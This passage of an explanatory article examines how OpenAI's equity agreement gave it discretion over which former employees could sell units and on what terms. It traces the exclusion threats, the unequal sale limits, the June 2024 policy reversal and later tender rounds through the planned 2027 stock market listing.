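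OpenAI had ordinary reasons to control sales. The agreement barred transfers that would force the company to register its interests with the SEC, push it past 2,000 holders of record, or turn it into a publicly traded partnership, which US law generally taxes as a corporation. But the agreement also let the company single out individual sellers, which none of these reasons required.

### Two powers over people who left

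Under Section 7.9, which covers tender offers, vested units "may be eligible" for sale. The manager, OpenAI GP, decides which holders may take part, how many units they may sell, when, at what price and to whom. The section does not require the manager to treat current and former staff alike or forbid it to exclude a critic. Aestas is a Delaware company, and Delaware law does not let the parties to such an agreement waive the implied duty of good faith. An excluded critic could therefore have sued, but courts apply that duty sparingly where a contract expressly grants discretion.

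Anyone who leaves becomes an "Assignee", who keeps a claim to payouts but loses most other rights. Section 7.8(g) allows the company to force an Assignee to sell at any time, in its "sole and absolute discretion", for cash equal to the "Fair Market Value" of the interest. Former employees have no right to demand cash for their interest. They also cannot see the company's books, which would make it hard to dispute the valuation, though once a year they can pay an independent accounting firm to check that they have received the payouts due to them.

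Former staff worried about how low the valuation could go. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* reported on 11 June 2024 that for every grant of units, they had to send the US tax authority a document stating that the units' fair market value was $0. Some asked OpenAI whether it could take their equity for nothing. The company answered that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity or required a repurchase at $0, which left open what it might do later.

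The legal argument that OpenAI could buy back vested units for nothing looks weak, though the worry was understandable. A new unit is only a claim on future profits, so it can reasonably count as worthless on the day of the grant, but that doesn't make it worthless years later. OpenAI would have struggled to defend a price of zero after investors had paid large sums for the same units. The more realistic danger was that OpenAI would force former employees to sell at a fair price just before the units became worth much more.

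### The threat of exclusion

In new exit papers reviewed by Vox, OpenAI warned a departing employee that if he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other sale that the company arranged while it was private. This was compatible with Altman's promise about vested equity, because the employee would still have owned his units.

CNBC saw the same warning in an exit agreement and found that signing did not guarantee access to a sale. Former employees also had to be in compliance with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI", so someone who signed and later annoyed the company might still be excluded.

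When Vox asked whether OpenAI had used this tactic or planned to, a spokesperson replied that former employees had historically "been eligible to sell at the same price regardless of where they work", and that the company didn't expect this to change. In June a spokesperson told CNBC that OpenAI had offered all "eligible" current and former employees chances to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed on leaving. If that was true, OpenAI had probably never carried out its threat. But the company decided who was eligible, so the statement gave little protection to anyone OpenAI might exclude in future.

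Piper wanted a firmer commitment that OpenAI would not exclude anyone from equity sales for refusing to sign a document or for criticising the company. In late May a former employee asked OpenAI whether it would exclude people from tender events "under any circumstances", and if so, which ones. He told CNBC that he had not received a response. OpenAI said it was answering individual inquiries.

### Same price, unequal access

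Former employees could get the same price as current employees and still be much worse off, because they sold later and could sell less. In an internal document that CNBC obtained, OpenAI described its three past tender rounds, held in mid-2021, between April and June 2023, and between November 2023 and March 2024. Former employees typically sold months after current ones. In at least two rounds, they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

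Suppose a current employee and a former employee each have $12 million of vested units. Suppose also that OpenAI holds one tender offer a year, as it told staff it would try to do, and that the price stays the same.

| Seller | Limit per round | Left after the first round | Rounds needed to sell everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current employee | $10 million | $2 million | 2 |
| Former employee | $2 million | $10 million | 6 |
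| Former employee whom OpenAI excludes | $0 | $12 million | No number is enough |

The current employee finishes selling about a year after the first round, and the former employee after about five years. The former employee therefore loses more if the price falls and gains more if it rises, though a rise also means she needs more rounds to sell, because the limit is in dollars. Throughout those years she has a reason not to upset OpenAI, which decides whether she can take part. A low limit could therefore discourage criticism even if OpenAI never excluded anyone.

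OpenAI put former employees who worked at competitors in a third category. They could not join the official tender and sold directly to OpenAI or to investors it had approved in advance. The company said the law required it to share certain information with every buyer and seller in the same tender. In earlier rounds, that information had included detailed financial data and the terms of unannounced deals with Microsoft, which OpenAI did not want a competitor's staff to see.

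This reasonably explains a separate channel, but not the lower limit for someone who had left to teach or rest. For former staff in general, OpenAI gave two other reasons. It wanted to avoid delaying sales by current employees, and to learn how much those employees wanted to sell before committing to terms for former staff. In effect, former employees were left with whatever room to sell remained after current staff had sold.

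The specialists CNBC consulted did not think OpenAI was unique. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, said the company seemed to be "playing hardball", but that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over resales of their equity. Larry Albukerk, whose firm helps tech workers sell shares before a listing, agreed that companies have wide latitude if the contract provides for it. But he thought using that latitude was bad for morale, because every employee eventually leaves.

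Two lawyers who spoke anonymously were more critical of how OpenAI treated former employees who worked at competitors. One saw a plausible legal claim, because the Federal Trade Commission had voted in April 2024 to ban non-compete agreements, including terms that penalise a worker for joining a competitor. A federal court in Texas struck down that rule in August, before it took effect. California's law against non-compete agreements remained in force, but none of the cases CNBC described had tested it against this kind of limit on selling equity.

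### The reversal of June 2024

OpenAI abandoned most of these rules within two weeks of CNBC's article. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* reported on 24 June that the company had announced the change in a document shared with holders through its equity software. Current and former staff would have the same sales limit, and former employees at competitors would join tender offers on the same terms as other former employees. OpenAI also promised that it "will not enforce" any provision forcing holders to sell at fair market value, and that it would revise its equity documents to match.

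Current employees kept one advantage. If holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy, OpenAI would let current staff sell first and cut back what former staff could sell.

OpenAI's firmest promise was about forced sales, because it committed itself for the future and named the provision it was giving up. It was less clear about whether former employees could be excluded from selling. An equal limit for "all sellers" helps only those the manager admits to the sale, and CNBC reported no promise to give up the manager's power to choose them. OpenAI's best assurance about exclusion was still its spokesperson's statement that past access had not depended on what people signed.

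OpenAI also left donation rounds, in which staff could give some of their vested equity to charity and receive tax benefits, out of the new policy. According to earlier messages that CNBC had seen, future rounds were not guaranteed and would probably be open "to active employees only".

### How former staff fared in later sales

The first big test came at the end of 2024, when the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of equity at $210 a share. Goldman (2024) reported the terms in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees*, citing a source with knowledge of the deal. About 400 current and former employees could take part if they had received their equity more than two years earlier. Current and former employees had the same limit of $10 million each.

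Holders had $2 billion of eligible equity. If they all tried to sell everything, $400 million would go unsold, and because the rule favoured current staff, former employees would bear the whole shortfall. OpenAI guaranteed current staff the full $10 million each but former staff only $2 million. The former employee with $12 million of units could hope to sell $10 million, but she could count on only $2 million, no more than the old rules allowed.

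OpenAI appears to have kept its promise to former employees at competitors. Goldman noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left to found Anthropic, seemed to meet the criteria for selling. If they were eligible, working for one of OpenAI's closest competitors no longer disqualified someone from selling. Anthropic declined to comment on whether any of its employees took part.

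The next large sale closed in October 2025 at a valuation of $500 billion, as Ghaffary (2025) reported in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX*. More than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of equity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. OpenAI had raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million at investors' request but kept the two-year rule.

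OpenAI probably did not cut back former employees' sales this time. It had raised the offer to $10.3 billion, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Upsizes Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500 Billion Valuation*, which drew on CNBC's reporting, but holders sold only about two-thirds of that amount. The news summary *OpenAI Employees Cash Out $6.6B in Shares at $500B Valuation* attributes the lower total to how many employees chose to take part, so OpenAI had no need to ration sales.

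In August 2026 current and former employees sold about $7 billion more in shares, at a valuation of $852 billion. Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI bought the shares itself instead of bringing in outside investors. Former employees were again allowed to sell, though Calcalist gave no separate figures for them. Because OpenAI was the buyer, former employees depended on it for the money as well as for permission to sell.

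None of these accounts mentions a former employee whom OpenAI excluded from selling equity for refusing to sign or for criticising the company. This is decent evidence in OpenAI's favour, because reporters were following the issue and anyone excluded would have had good reason to contact them. It is weaker evidence about people who kept quiet to be safe.

Donations took much longer to resolve. In November 2025, Hayden Field reported in The Verge article *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* that the company had opened a donation round to current and former employees. The previous rounds were in 2021 and 2022. Staff had expected another soon after the early 2024 tender offer, but OpenAI put it on hold, and a source told Field it was about 18 months late. Participants had less time to decide than the 20 business days US rules require for a tender offer, and some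 had fewer units left to give because they had so little notice.

Field also reported that holders had sold in October for about $430 a unit, and that fair market value had since risen to about $483. The October price was roughly double SoftBank's price of $210 ten months earlier. A former employee whom OpenAI had bought out at SoftBank's price under section 7.8(g) would have received fair market value but missed that gain.

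### Did OpenAI change the documents?

It is unclear whether OpenAI rewrote the Aestas agreement as it had promised. As reported, the changes Kwon and Altman described in the summer of 2024 did not cover the power to buy out former employees or to choose who may sell.

The October 2025 restructuring may have made those clauses obsolete. OpenAI's for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, which is legally required to pursue its mission as well as profit. Former employees had previously held an unusual claim on future profits. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all equity holders now own "the same type of traditional stock", and current and former employees and investors together hold 47 percent of the company.

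If former employees hold that stock directly, sections 7.8(g) and 7.9, which govern interests in Aestas, should no longer apply. If Aestas or a successor holds it for them, similar terms could have survived. OpenAI's description of the new structure does not address resale or buyback terms. Ordinary stock in a private company often has its own resale limits, so the change to stock would not by itself have let former employees sell to anyone they liked.

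### The planned stock market listing

A stock market listing would largely end this dependence, because former employees could sell to the public without an invitation from OpenAI. In June 2026, the company announced that it had filed confidentially for a listing (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September, Altman ruled out a listing before 2027, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

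*OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by 1 December OpenAI expected to go public in the first half of 2027. Existing shareholders usually have to wait about six months after a company goes public before they can sell. If OpenAI keeps to its timetable and sets the usual wait, former employees could begin selling freely in the second half of 2027.
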